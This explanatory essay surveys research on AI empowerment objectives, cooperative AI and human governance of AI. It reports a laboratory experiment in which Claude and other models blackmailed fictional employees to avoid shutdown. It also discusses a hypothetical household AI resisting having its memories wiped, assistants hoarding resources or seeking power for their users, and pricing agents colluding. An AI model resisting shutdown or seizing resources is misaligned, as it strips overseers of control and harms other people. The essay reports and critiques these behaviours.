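The measure is attractive because an assistant can keep many outcomes within a person's reach without knowing which ones she wants. People's goals are hard to write down and change over time, and a system that tries to satisfy them may learn to manipulate them. Switching the assistant off is one of the outcomes to be kept within her reach, so the assistant has some reason to leave her able to do it.

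### Training assistants this way

The idea of raising a human's empowerment, rather than a robot's own, predates chatbots. *Goal Revelation* credits Salge and Polani with proposing in 2017 to replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with a combination of three rules about empowerment, one of which was to keep the human's high. In 2020, Du and colleagues developed a working algorithm for assisting people by increasing their empowerment. It estimated how much a person could affect from a given position by simulating random sequences of actions, and the assistant then acted to improve that position.

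Simulating enough futures becomes impractical in anything much bigger than a game. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximum with "effective empowerment", the mutual information between later states and what the person actually does while the assistant is helping. A program can learn this from examples. The assistant also gets credit for helping the person reach positions in which she will have more influence later. The drawback is that effective empowerment depends on her habits. If the traveller takes the Lyon train every time, her effective empowerment is zero, whether or not she could have gone to the other three cities.

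Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then spend time fixing the part it guessed wrong. The researchers reasoned that if a model can predict what a programmer will type next, she gains little influence over the program by typing it herself, so the assistant may as well type it. When the model cannot predict what she will type, she has probably reached a decision, and the assistant should stop.

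They took finished programs, cut each at a random point, and had a language model estimate how likely the rest was, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold and trained the assistant to suggest that much. With a threshold of 80 per cent and tokens that are each 95 per cent likely, the assistant would suggest four tokens, because their combined probability is 81 per cent and a fifth would lower it to 77.

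On 554 competitive programming problems, the assistants raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally trained baseline, nearly tripling it. But the simulated programmer was a language model that had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants were learning to anticipate the same model they would be helping.

The researchers also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the empowerment assistant and a baseline. About 78 per cent said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. If people had no real preference, a majority at least that large would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the baseline, and its suggestions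 were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the baseline's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They did not find its suggestions reliably more relevant.

This is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more options, which the researchers never measured directly. Their method treats a choice's unpredictability as an upper limit on its influence, but an unpredictable choice, such as the name of a variable, may still have very little influence. The threshold also matters a great deal. After a pilot study, the researchers set it at one in sixteen for the human participants. If each token had a 95 per cent probability, that would let the assistant write 54 tokens before stopping, rather than four.

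The bigger problem is with the researchers' hope of extending the method beyond code to agents that act automatically whenever they can infer what the person would do. Predictable actions can still be important. Most people would object to a machine casting the vote of someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years, even though her choice is very easy to predict.

### How today's assistants behave

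Sturgeon and colleagues defined human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours that ought to support it and tested 25 language models on each. A model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and a second model scored every reply by starting at ten and deducting points for faults. In one message, a statistics student asked for help seeing why a measure of fit kept falling, but asked the assistant not to explain it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions and proposed an experiment, and scored ten, while the older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

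| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the assistant become a partner, friend or adviser | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
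| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as liking palindromes, that conflicts with a usual benefit like money | 42.1% |

Scores varied widely between developers and between behaviours. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models scored 59.5 per cent and xAI's 17.8 per cent. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1 per cent. Agency support did not consistently improve as models became more capable. Four of the newest models in the test scored between 62 and 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, which most older models hardly ever did. But three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so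 the scores do not describe current products, but they show that a developer can train this behaviour into a model and then lose it in later ones.

The low scores partly reflect the researchers' judgments about what agency requires, and people disagree about that. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the scoring model's ratings matched their average moderately well, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An individual rater's agreement with the average of the other raters was lower, at 0.32. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the test as a leaderboard or training models to maximise their scores on it.

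The test also exposes a conflict within the extension view. The xAI models did well on behaviours that mostly involve going along with the user, and worst on the two that most require resisting her. An AI that is purely an extension of someone's will would make the life decision when she asked it to, while one that protects her agency would sometimes hand the decision back. Suleyman's companion is supposed to protect a user's agency in this way, but that requires somebody at Microsoft to decide when her wishes conflict with her best interests.

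### When one person's options cost another's

All the experiments so far involve one person and one assistant, but the main technical objection to the empowerment measure arises when there are two people. Suppose an office has four meeting rooms, and Ana and Ben each have priority for two of them. Each can choose between two outcomes, which gives each of them 1 bit of empowerment. Ana then gets an assistant trained to maximise her empowerment. Without any hostility towards Ben, it reserves all four rooms overnight so that she can choose among them in the morning, which leaves her with 2 bits and Ben with none.

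Training the assistant on the sum of everyone's empowerment would not favour the fair arrangement, because the total is 2 bits now, just as it was before. The assistant could instead maximise the empowerment of whoever has least, which would give Ben his rooms back. That fails if a third colleague is at home ill and has no rooms to choose from whatever the assistant does, because the lowest score is then zero in every arrangement. A third approach is to forbid the assistant from reducing anyone else's options at all, but Ana could then hardly book a room, since nobody else can have a room she takes.

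Offices have booking rules, and assistants should probably follow the same rules as people. This would work for many everyday conflicts. But people wrote those rules for colleagues who forget to book and can't watch the calendar all night, so the rules may need rewriting once every employee has an assistant that watches it constantly. The measure cannot determine the new rules, because somebody has to decide whose options count and for how much.

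The companies' answer is to give everyone an AI. Altman and Pachocki argue that the world is safer when power is spread widely, because more people can then help build defences against the harm AI does. Ben's assistant would compete with Ana's, and neither would easily get all four rooms. This is a good reason not to reserve the best systems for a few people, but it is less convincing as an answer to serious misuse. Sturgeon and colleagues note that supporting a user's agency can do great harm if it lets her threaten cybersecurity or biosecurity. A million well-meaning users with the same AI may not be able to stop one who wants to release a pathogen. Zuckerberg seems to accept some of this, since he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which systems it released openly.

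The AI could also gain influence of its own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the same formula to an AI agent's own actions to measure how capable the agent is. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained to raise its own empowerment would become a power-seeking agent, but say their work does not pose this risk because it concerns human-AI collaboration. That seems right for a program that completes code, but a general assistant might find that the best way to widen its user's options is to acquire money, accounts and influence on her behalf, in which case its power would grow along with hers.

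### Plans that go further than tools

OpenAI's plans go beyond what people usually call a tool. Altman and Pachocki list three main goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. They say they want to build it because alignment is a hard research problem, and people will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes quickly enough. They want the system to remain steerable and accountable. OpenAI believes that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research alongside its own researchers.

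"In tandem" could mean augmentation, but they also want the system to "increasingly automate the research process itself". Much of research is deciding which ideas are worth trying, which is close to the role they reserve for people everywhere else. They may intend people to choose the large questions and AI to choose the small ones. The human role would then depend on which questions count as large. They also expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, which will put pressure on anyone who slows it down.

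Another goal is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence). In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that OpenAI still defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, a personal AGI would probably be better than its owner at most of her job and able to do it without her. She could own it as a shareholder owns a company, and give it orders, but it would be strange to call it a tool she works with.

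Smith asks whether the talk of augmentation is only public relations. The industry had become unpopular by telling people that it would make them unemployable, and OpenAI could gain by looking friendlier than Anthropic, whose chief executive keeps warning about job losses. In 2021 Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. But Smith finds that Altman has consistently said in recent years that people will find new things to do, so his message has changed less than it seems. Altman also said in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about how much AI would affect jobs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). He may well be right to change his forecast, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI designs its systems.

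Other critics look at what employers do with AI. Neowin reports that King, which makes Candy Crush, laid off developers who had just built AI tools for designing the game's levels, and that Indeed and Glassdoor cut 1,300 jobs after their AI improved at matching candidates to employers. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman dice che OpenAI non vuole sostituirci con l'AI* argues that stating principles does not free the makers of such tools from responsibility when companies use them to reduce staff. These cuts are evidence that Altman cannot keep the promise by himself, though not that he was insincere, since neither outlet traces them to an OpenAI product. An employer usually decides whether AI augments a worker or automates her job, and competition may force the employer's choice. Dean Ball argues in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* that a company with almost no human labour might outdo people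 who use AI as an aid.

The companies can reply that they have accepted competitive disadvantages to keep people in control. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, and Suleyman admits that this could let less safe rivals develop faster. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which OpenAI says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. iProfesional's *Sam Altman rechazó comparar la IA con la Revolución Industrial* (2026) adds that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's safety standards.

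These decisions matter, but they concern whether people can control AI, while the critics question whether people will still have anything to do. A company could answer the critics more directly by giving up some capability or revenue to keep users involved in the work. Smith suggests that the slogan could also come true with less sacrifice, because researchers who keep saying that AI is a tool for people to use may begin to believe it and choose different projects. There is little evidence for this so far.

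OpenAI has also acknowledged that AI could become too capable to remain an extension of each person. In an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary in November 2026, summarised by The Free Press Journal, the company wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. It argued that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding.

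## The view that AI should be a cooperating partner

If AI becomes too capable to be an extension of anyone's will, people could treat it as a separate agent and try to make it a good partner. The best-developed research programme for this began with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020). Allan Dafoe was then at Oxford, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They argued that researchers had concentrated on the intelligence of individual machines and should also work on social intelligence, the ability of groups to solve problems together.

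Cooperative AI, as they defined it, aims at joint welfare, so the humans and machines involved can have different goals. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both are better off if the sale goes through. The definition excludes only pure conflict, in which whatever helps one side hurts the other.

Pure conflict is rare in life, but many of AI's most famous successes have been in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and poker. Dafoe and colleagues estimated from a rough keyword count that 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to work on interacting agents went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

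The programme covers machines cooperating with other machines, as when two self-driving cars merge into one lane, and with people, as when a self-driving car deals with a human driver. It also covers machines helping people cooperate with each other, for example by translating between them. Researchers can work from the perspective of one participant who wants to cooperate better, or of a planner who wants better rules for everyone.

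Dafoe and colleagues warned that without a precise scope, "cooperative AI" could acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning" and absorb ideas such as aligned, trustworthy or beneficial AI. They left alignment largely outside the programme. They describe it as a problem of "vertical" coordination between a person and the machine that works for her. Assistance games, in which the machine has to learn her goal, are also vertical. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. For example, the assistant that reserved all four meeting rooms for Ana was perfectly aligned with her. Cooperative AI researchers would study how it could reach a better arrangement with Ben's assistant.

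Dafoe and several co-authors restated the case in Nature in 2021. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity founded the same year, funds research in the field.

### What a partner has to be able to do

Dafoe and colleagues listed four capabilities that cooperation needs, and illustrated all of them with self-driving cars.

Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by working out what they know and want. For example, if a pedestrian is walking fast and looking at her phone, a self-driving car has to judge whether she has noticed the car.

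Communication lets agents share what they know and intend. A car that suddenly sees debris on the road should be able to warn the cars behind it quickly and precisely. Communication also helps when everybody knows the facts but nobody knows what the others will choose. In a game called the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 point each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. If p is the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag, then going for it is worth

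p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1.2) = 2.2p − 1.2

This is above zero only if p is more than about 55 per cent, so two hunters who each think the other is equally likely to choose the hare or the stag will both hunt hares. One of them can prevent this by saying she will hunt the stag. The other has reason to believe her, because a hunter who expects to be believed wants to do what she has announced.

Talk is less useful when interests conflict, because people have a reason to mislead each other. Commitment can help in those cases. Suppose a car in heavy traffic needs to cross several lanes. A driver in the next lane would make room if the car kept moving, but not if it stayed in front of her. If the car can bind itself to keep moving, she will let it in, and both will benefit.

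Institutions are the rules and norms that make cooperation easier for a whole population. One example is a congestion charge set at the level that benefits people most. Another is a navigation app that spreads out traffic so that drivers generally arrive sooner, while giving each driver a reason to follow its directions.

In these examples, the passengers want to get somewhere, and their cars do the understanding, signalling and committing. Dafoe and colleagues expected that as AI improves, cooperation between people will increasingly take place between their machines. The programme can therefore succeed completely while leaving people no role except having preferences. That may be fine for traffic, but most people would want a larger role in deciding how their city is run.

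### Why skill is not cooperation

A machine can be very good at a task but bad at doing it with a person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it on a dish, which earns the team 20 points. They have to serve as many soups as possible in a fixed time without getting in each other's way.

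Developers often train game-playing AI by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. This works well in competitive games because an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent relies on its partner to make the best move and expects 8 points for the team, but the partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1.

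To train an agent for human partners, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and built a program that imitated them. One agent then practised with this program, while others practised with copies of themselves or with a small group of other AI agents. The agents trained with copies of themselves did extremely well with each other. But when paired with a second imitation of human play, built from different recordings, they struggled to match an agent that merely copied people.

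The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was smaller than in the simulations but statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games in which people had mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Some real users will also watch the AI or get in its way, so the second result matters too.

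The agents' failures are at least as informative as their scores. In one kitchen the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they went round in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until she gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. In games with the self-play agents, people did most of the cooperating by learning the agents' habits and working around them, which probably raised those agents' scores.

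### Practising with more partners

Recording people is slow and expensive, so in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) replaced the human model with a varied population of AI partners. They trained several agents by self-play and saved copies of each at different stages, so that the population included beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. When paired with people, the new agent scored significantly higher than self-play agents, and higher than agents trained with a human model. People also strongly preferred it as a partner.

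But these partners, which differed in skill and habits, were all trying to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that when a player preferred tomatoes to onions, an agent trained by Strouse's method ignored the preference and added onions, which produced mixed soups that nobody had ordered and that earned nothing. A person who likes tomatoes isn't playing badly by her own standards, and a good partner would have noticed her preference.

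A partner can also be competent but follow unfamiliar conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent with partners that followed different conventions, then tested it and three other agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent to beat 3.25, the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. This evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen.

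In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if an agent practised in many kitchens, because a trick that depends on one layout would be useless in another. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, credit Jha and colleagues with showing in 2025 that this can work with human partners. Zhang and colleagues varied the partners as well as the kitchens. They also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next move.

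They tested it with 73 people, each of whom played one game with it and one with each of five other agents, including those from 2021 and 2023. It had the highest average score, even though four of the other five had trained in the kitchens used for the test and it had not. People found it more adaptable than the others, less frustrating and less often in the way. The researchers were testing their own method, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the result.

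The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, a nearby pot needed two onions and a farther pot needed one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearby pot, since the partner could be expected to bring the last one. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the other pot and finish that soup itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent tracks a partner's general level better than the partner's particular intentions.

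These experiments show that developers can train AI to work much better with people than self-play allows, but not that including a person is worthwhile. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, two self-play agents usually scored more than any agent could with a simulated human, though in one kitchen the mixed team scored more. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested 40 people, also reports that human-AI pairs generally scored lower than AI pairs, and attributes this to differences in the players' experience. A person may well do better with an AI partner than with another person, but the team would usually do even better if a second AI replaced the person.

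Overcooked is also an easy test, because both cooks get the same reward and so have no reason to lie, break a promise or take more than a fair share. It tests understanding but barely tests commitment or institutions, which people need when they want different things.

### Researching together

In December 2025, two researchers at Meta applied the idea of partnership to AI research. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, objected to the goal of building AI that improves itself without people. They proposed "co-improvement", in which humans and AI do the research together and each makes the other better at it. They called the hoped-for result "co-superintelligence" because people would also gain knowledge and abilities beyond those they have now.

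They pointed out that AI became good at coding after developers focused a lot of effort on it, and said they expect the same to be true of collaboration. They asked researchers to build benchmarks and training data for helping people at every stage of a project: choosing the problem, inventing a method, designing and running experiments, finding out why something failed, and writing up the results. They also wanted AI that can help a group compare views, structure a debate and agree on what to do next. The purpose is to improve research, not to produce more automatically written papers.

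Weston and Foerster left the design of these benchmarks open. A benchmark for co-improvement should compare the pair with the AI alone as well as with the human alone. If a researcher solves 30 problems out of 100 alone and 70 with an AI, but the AI alone solves 75, her involvement has made the results worse. The benchmark should also test the researcher by herself a year later, since she is supposed to have improved too.

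They wanted to keep people involved because AI was not yet mature enough to do all the research alone, and because people can steer the work in a good direction. They knew the first reason was temporary, since they expected AI eventually to far surpass people on every measure. The second could last longer, but a researcher who can no longer follow the work can't do much to steer it. They still imagined a world in which humans are "always a necessary" part of decisions, but didn't explain what would keep humans necessary.

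They also expected co-improvement, if it succeeds, to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, the same outcome as the approach they rejected. Co-improvement has the advantage of giving people more chances to influence the system during its development, but it gives them no particular role afterward. In this respect their proposal resembles the interim period Licklider described.

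### Superintelligence trained alone

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argued that the usual way of training AI is wrong for a world full of other agents. They called it solipsistic because developers train a system on fixed data and test it on fixed questions, as though nothing would react to it. They doubted that a superintelligence built this way would learn to cooperate just by becoming more capable.

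In one imagined scenario, competing AI systems make restaurant reservations on a Friday evening in San Francisco. The systems learn to make phantom bookings to get as many confirmed seats as possible for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise in response to the false demand. Although every system has done what its designers asked, by the end of the evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

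In the standard mathematics of sequential decisions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. This rule doesn't depend on the agent's strategy, π. But when developers release a system, other people and machines adapt to its strategy, so the rule becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). For example, a booking system might learn from old records that 10 per cent of diners cancel and that restaurants don't mind. If every user's system then books two tables and cancels one, at least half of all bookings are cancelled, and restaurants start asking for deposits. Trivedi and colleagues called it self-undermining when a system spoils the pattern it relied on, and expected this to happen faster as systems get better at exploiting patterns.

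Trivedi and colleagues argued that even a very capable system might fail to predict these reactions, because its release creates a situation with no precedent in the data, people who know they are being predicted may change their plans, and nobody can model every combination of responses. They added that a correct prediction would not make the system's decision legitimate. People in an open society expect to be able to challenge important decisions and disagree about values.

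They therefore asked for tests in which the other participants adapt to the system, for institutions designed along with the AI, and for developers to measure how people's skills change. Measuring skills is a useful addition to co-improvement because a human-AI team's score can keep rising while the human gets worse at the job, as might happen if young radiologists learned to read scans only with the AI's annotations.

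The diagnosis seems right for markets and other places where people compete, but the conclusion about superintelligence is less secure. Trivedi and colleagues described the extreme case as an AI that can anticipate everything except the response to its own release. Such an AI would cooperate badly almost by definition, but a real one could keep learning after its release, or practise beforehand with simulated people who react to it. The Overcooked results also suggest that training with fixed partners can teach an agent much of what it needs to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent only with partners whose strategies did not change, and it still adapted to real people. This is limited evidence against the conclusion, because a shared kitchen is much simpler than a restaurant market.

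Researchers also use "cooperation" in different senses, a sign of the vagueness that Dafoe and colleagues warned about. Dafoe and colleagues meant improving the joint welfare of a given set of agents. Trivedi and colleagues mean the process by which a society chooses among the stable arrangements available to it, which can include competition. Weston and Foerster mostly mean working together on research. An AI could be cooperative in one of these senses and not in the others, so a company that promises cooperative AI should say which it means.

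### What else the skills are good for

Dafoe and colleagues conceded that cooperation can harm people who are left out of it. Criminals cooperate, and so do companies that agree to keep prices high. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to.

Each of the four capabilities can also help someone deceive or coerce others.

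| Capability | Use in cooperation | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Learning what others want and know | Finding their weaknesses |
| Communication | Sending messages that others can trust | Telling lies that others believe |
| Commitment | Making credible promises | Making credible threats |
| Institutions | Designing rules that benefit everyone | Securing obedience, or bending the rules for a few |

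It may be impossible to train only the good uses of cooperative skills. Cooperation often depends on some coercion, such as the penalties that make a contract binding, and competition between groups has been one of the main ways people and animals learned to cooperate within their own groups.

Dafoe and colleagues replied with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They reasoned that cooperation directly helps those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. They also expected improvements in coercion to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither gains much advantage, whereas two people who both get better at cooperating both benefit. Finally, they pointed to history, in which larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, parasitic ones,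 from single cells up to states.

One proposal is to favour skills that mainly help cooperation. For example, a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, so it is harder to use as a threat than a commitment that one side can make alone. Reputation systems and trustworthy mediators help honest people more than liars.

These replies are reasonable for agents of roughly equal ability but much weaker for people dealing with superintelligence. If only one side becomes a better negotiator, the other side's gains don't cancel out its advantage. An AI that is far better than people at reading intentions and choosing words could persuade them to accept a bad bargain, and they might leave thinking the negotiation had gone well. Giving each person an AI negotiator would restore some balance, but each person would then depend on their own AI being aligned with them, which is the vertical problem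 that Cooperative AI leaves to others. History is not very reassuring either, because the larger groups that did well have often done so at the expense of the people they absorbed.

### Partners with standing of their own

Some people would go further and make AIs partners with their own standing. Examples include the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto and proposals for symbiosis instead of alignment. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, AI would move from a vertical relationship, in which the human's preferences take priority, to a horizontal one, in which both sides' preferences count.

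Suppose a household AI wants to keep its memories and its owner wants to wipe the machine and sell it. On the symbiosis view, the two have a conflict of interest and should look for terms both can accept, whereas on the usual view of alignment, engineers should have built an AI that wouldn't mind being wiped. The symbiosis view has some merit. If AI systems turn out to have welfare, ignoring it would be wrong. And if alignment fails, people may be safer with an AI that has reasons to keep an agreement than with one they are trying and failing to control.

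But giving AIs moral standing makes joint welfare much harder to calculate. A company can copy an AI a million times in an afternoon. If every copy counts as much as a person, the copies' welfare could outweigh that of a city, and whoever owns the computers decides how many copies there are. If copies count for less, somebody has to decide how much less, and the AIs would have a stake in that decision.

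It is also unclear why a superintelligence would keep cooperating with people. The fig and the insect in Licklider's example stay together because neither can reproduce without the other. People would depend on the AI in much the same way, but the AI might need very little from them. Advocates can answer that they want an AI that cares about people as well as having interests of its own. Somebody would still have to make sure that it does care, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

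## The view that AI can do most of the work while people govern

People could keep authority over AI systems without working beside them, by letting AI do most of the work and making the political decisions themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has defended this view in essays since 2024. He stated it most plainly in a post on X on 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit printed in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

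In the post he separated two questions that he thought people often confuse. One is whether AI should govern, which he called a terrible idea. The other is whether AI should do whole tasks by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He said his view of such automation was mixed, but he expected it to save many lives.

His case against government by AI is an old case against autocracy. He wrote that people have claimed for millennia that autocrats decide faster and better than democracies. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He applies this "word for word" to AI.

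Governing gives people a role that does not depend on their skill. Licklider had people set the goals because machines could not yet do it. But in a democracy, a voter keeps her vote even when someone else has better judgment, so a machine's better judgment is no reason to take it away either.

But the argument does not rule out an AI official whom voters can dismiss. People object to autocrats largely because they cannot remove them. If voters let an AI system set interest rates and could take the power back whenever they liked, they would keep their self-determination, much as they do with an independent central bank. Amodei wants people to go on making political decisions themselves, so he needs a further reason to rule out such an official.

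### What it would require

Elected governments would need the power to stop a dangerous model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei used the US aviation regulator as his example. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds. There would also be safeguards against officials favouring some companies over others.

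Amodei also wants protection from governments. Soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but a drone army might obey whoever controlled it. He would make fully autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures, and would ban their use inside the country. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He would not fully entrust AI to companies either, and named Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one check on them.

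The next requirement is a limit on recursive self-improvement, because AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can control it or adjust to it. In the November post, Amodei repeated Anthropic's statement that it did not expect Claude to be able to do this safely without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". He did not say how much supervision would be meaningful.

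He would also slow or even stop some deployments to give workers time to adapt. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His later proposals include tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support. He regards his January proposals as ways to buy time, since he expects AI to eventually be able to do everything.

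Finally, people should be free to keep doing things themselves even when AI does them better. Amodei points out that people still devote their lives to chess and to climbing mountains. This freedom is easier to justify for hobbies than for professions, where one person's choice can put others at risk. A surgeon who prefers to operate herself, when an AI system's patients survive more often, is also choosing for her patients. Amodei also worries that people could agree to give up too much. Someone might let an AI watch her every move and tell her what to do and say, and have a good life but no freedom.

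He wants society, governments, companies and individual consumers to share the decisions about which tasks AI takes over, rather than leave them to a single authority. This fits his belief in democracy, but many separate decisions about tasks can together amount to a decision about who governs. A city council might vote to house the neediest families first and give an AI system 40,000 applications to rank. The system would have to judge whether a family of six in two rooms is needier than a couple with a disabled child on the fourth floor, a question the council never voted on. By the end, most of the city's housing policy would have come from the AI. Civil servants make such choices now, but there are many of them and they live in the city.

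### Claude's constitution

Anthropic has tried to train its AI, Claude, to respect human authority. Throughout the later stage of training, the company uses a constitution, a document that sets out values and principles for Claude. Amodei says the version published in January 2026 mostly gives Claude principles and the reasons for them instead of a long list of rules, and encourages it to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. He hopes this character will hold up in situations nobody foresaw.

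For now, the constitution puts safety ahead of Claude's other values. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape to defeat legitimate human oversight, even if it is confident that it knows better. It should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have always needed many others to go along with them. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could have refused, it has to be able to refuse too.

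The constitution is less categorical than Amodei's post about giving power to AI. Anthropic wrote that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It urged great caution about granting high-stakes powers that people could not take back and wanted to avoid doing so for now, which leaves open whether to grant them later.

Amodei's own evidence shows that the training is not yet reliable. When researchers told Claude in one laboratory experiment that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from other leading developers often did the same.

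### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang each spoke against handing society's future to AI. Neither named Anthropic, but *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that their target was a view common inside the company. Mills's unnamed sources said that some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once such systems can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse them that authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

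Mills also cited a product slide, several years old, that came to light in litigation. It described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence of what the company wants now, and the phrase is unclear, since a box suggests that somebody is keeping the god under control.

Amodei answered the same day in his post on X. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he would have argued for it publicly if he had thought it a good idea. He then accused unnamed rival chief executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while doing nothing different in their products. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). In a follow-up, reprinted in *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free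 will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), people familiar with discussions at the company still called the belief common. Both accounts could be true, because Amodei was stating his own view and the sources were mostly describing his employees' views.

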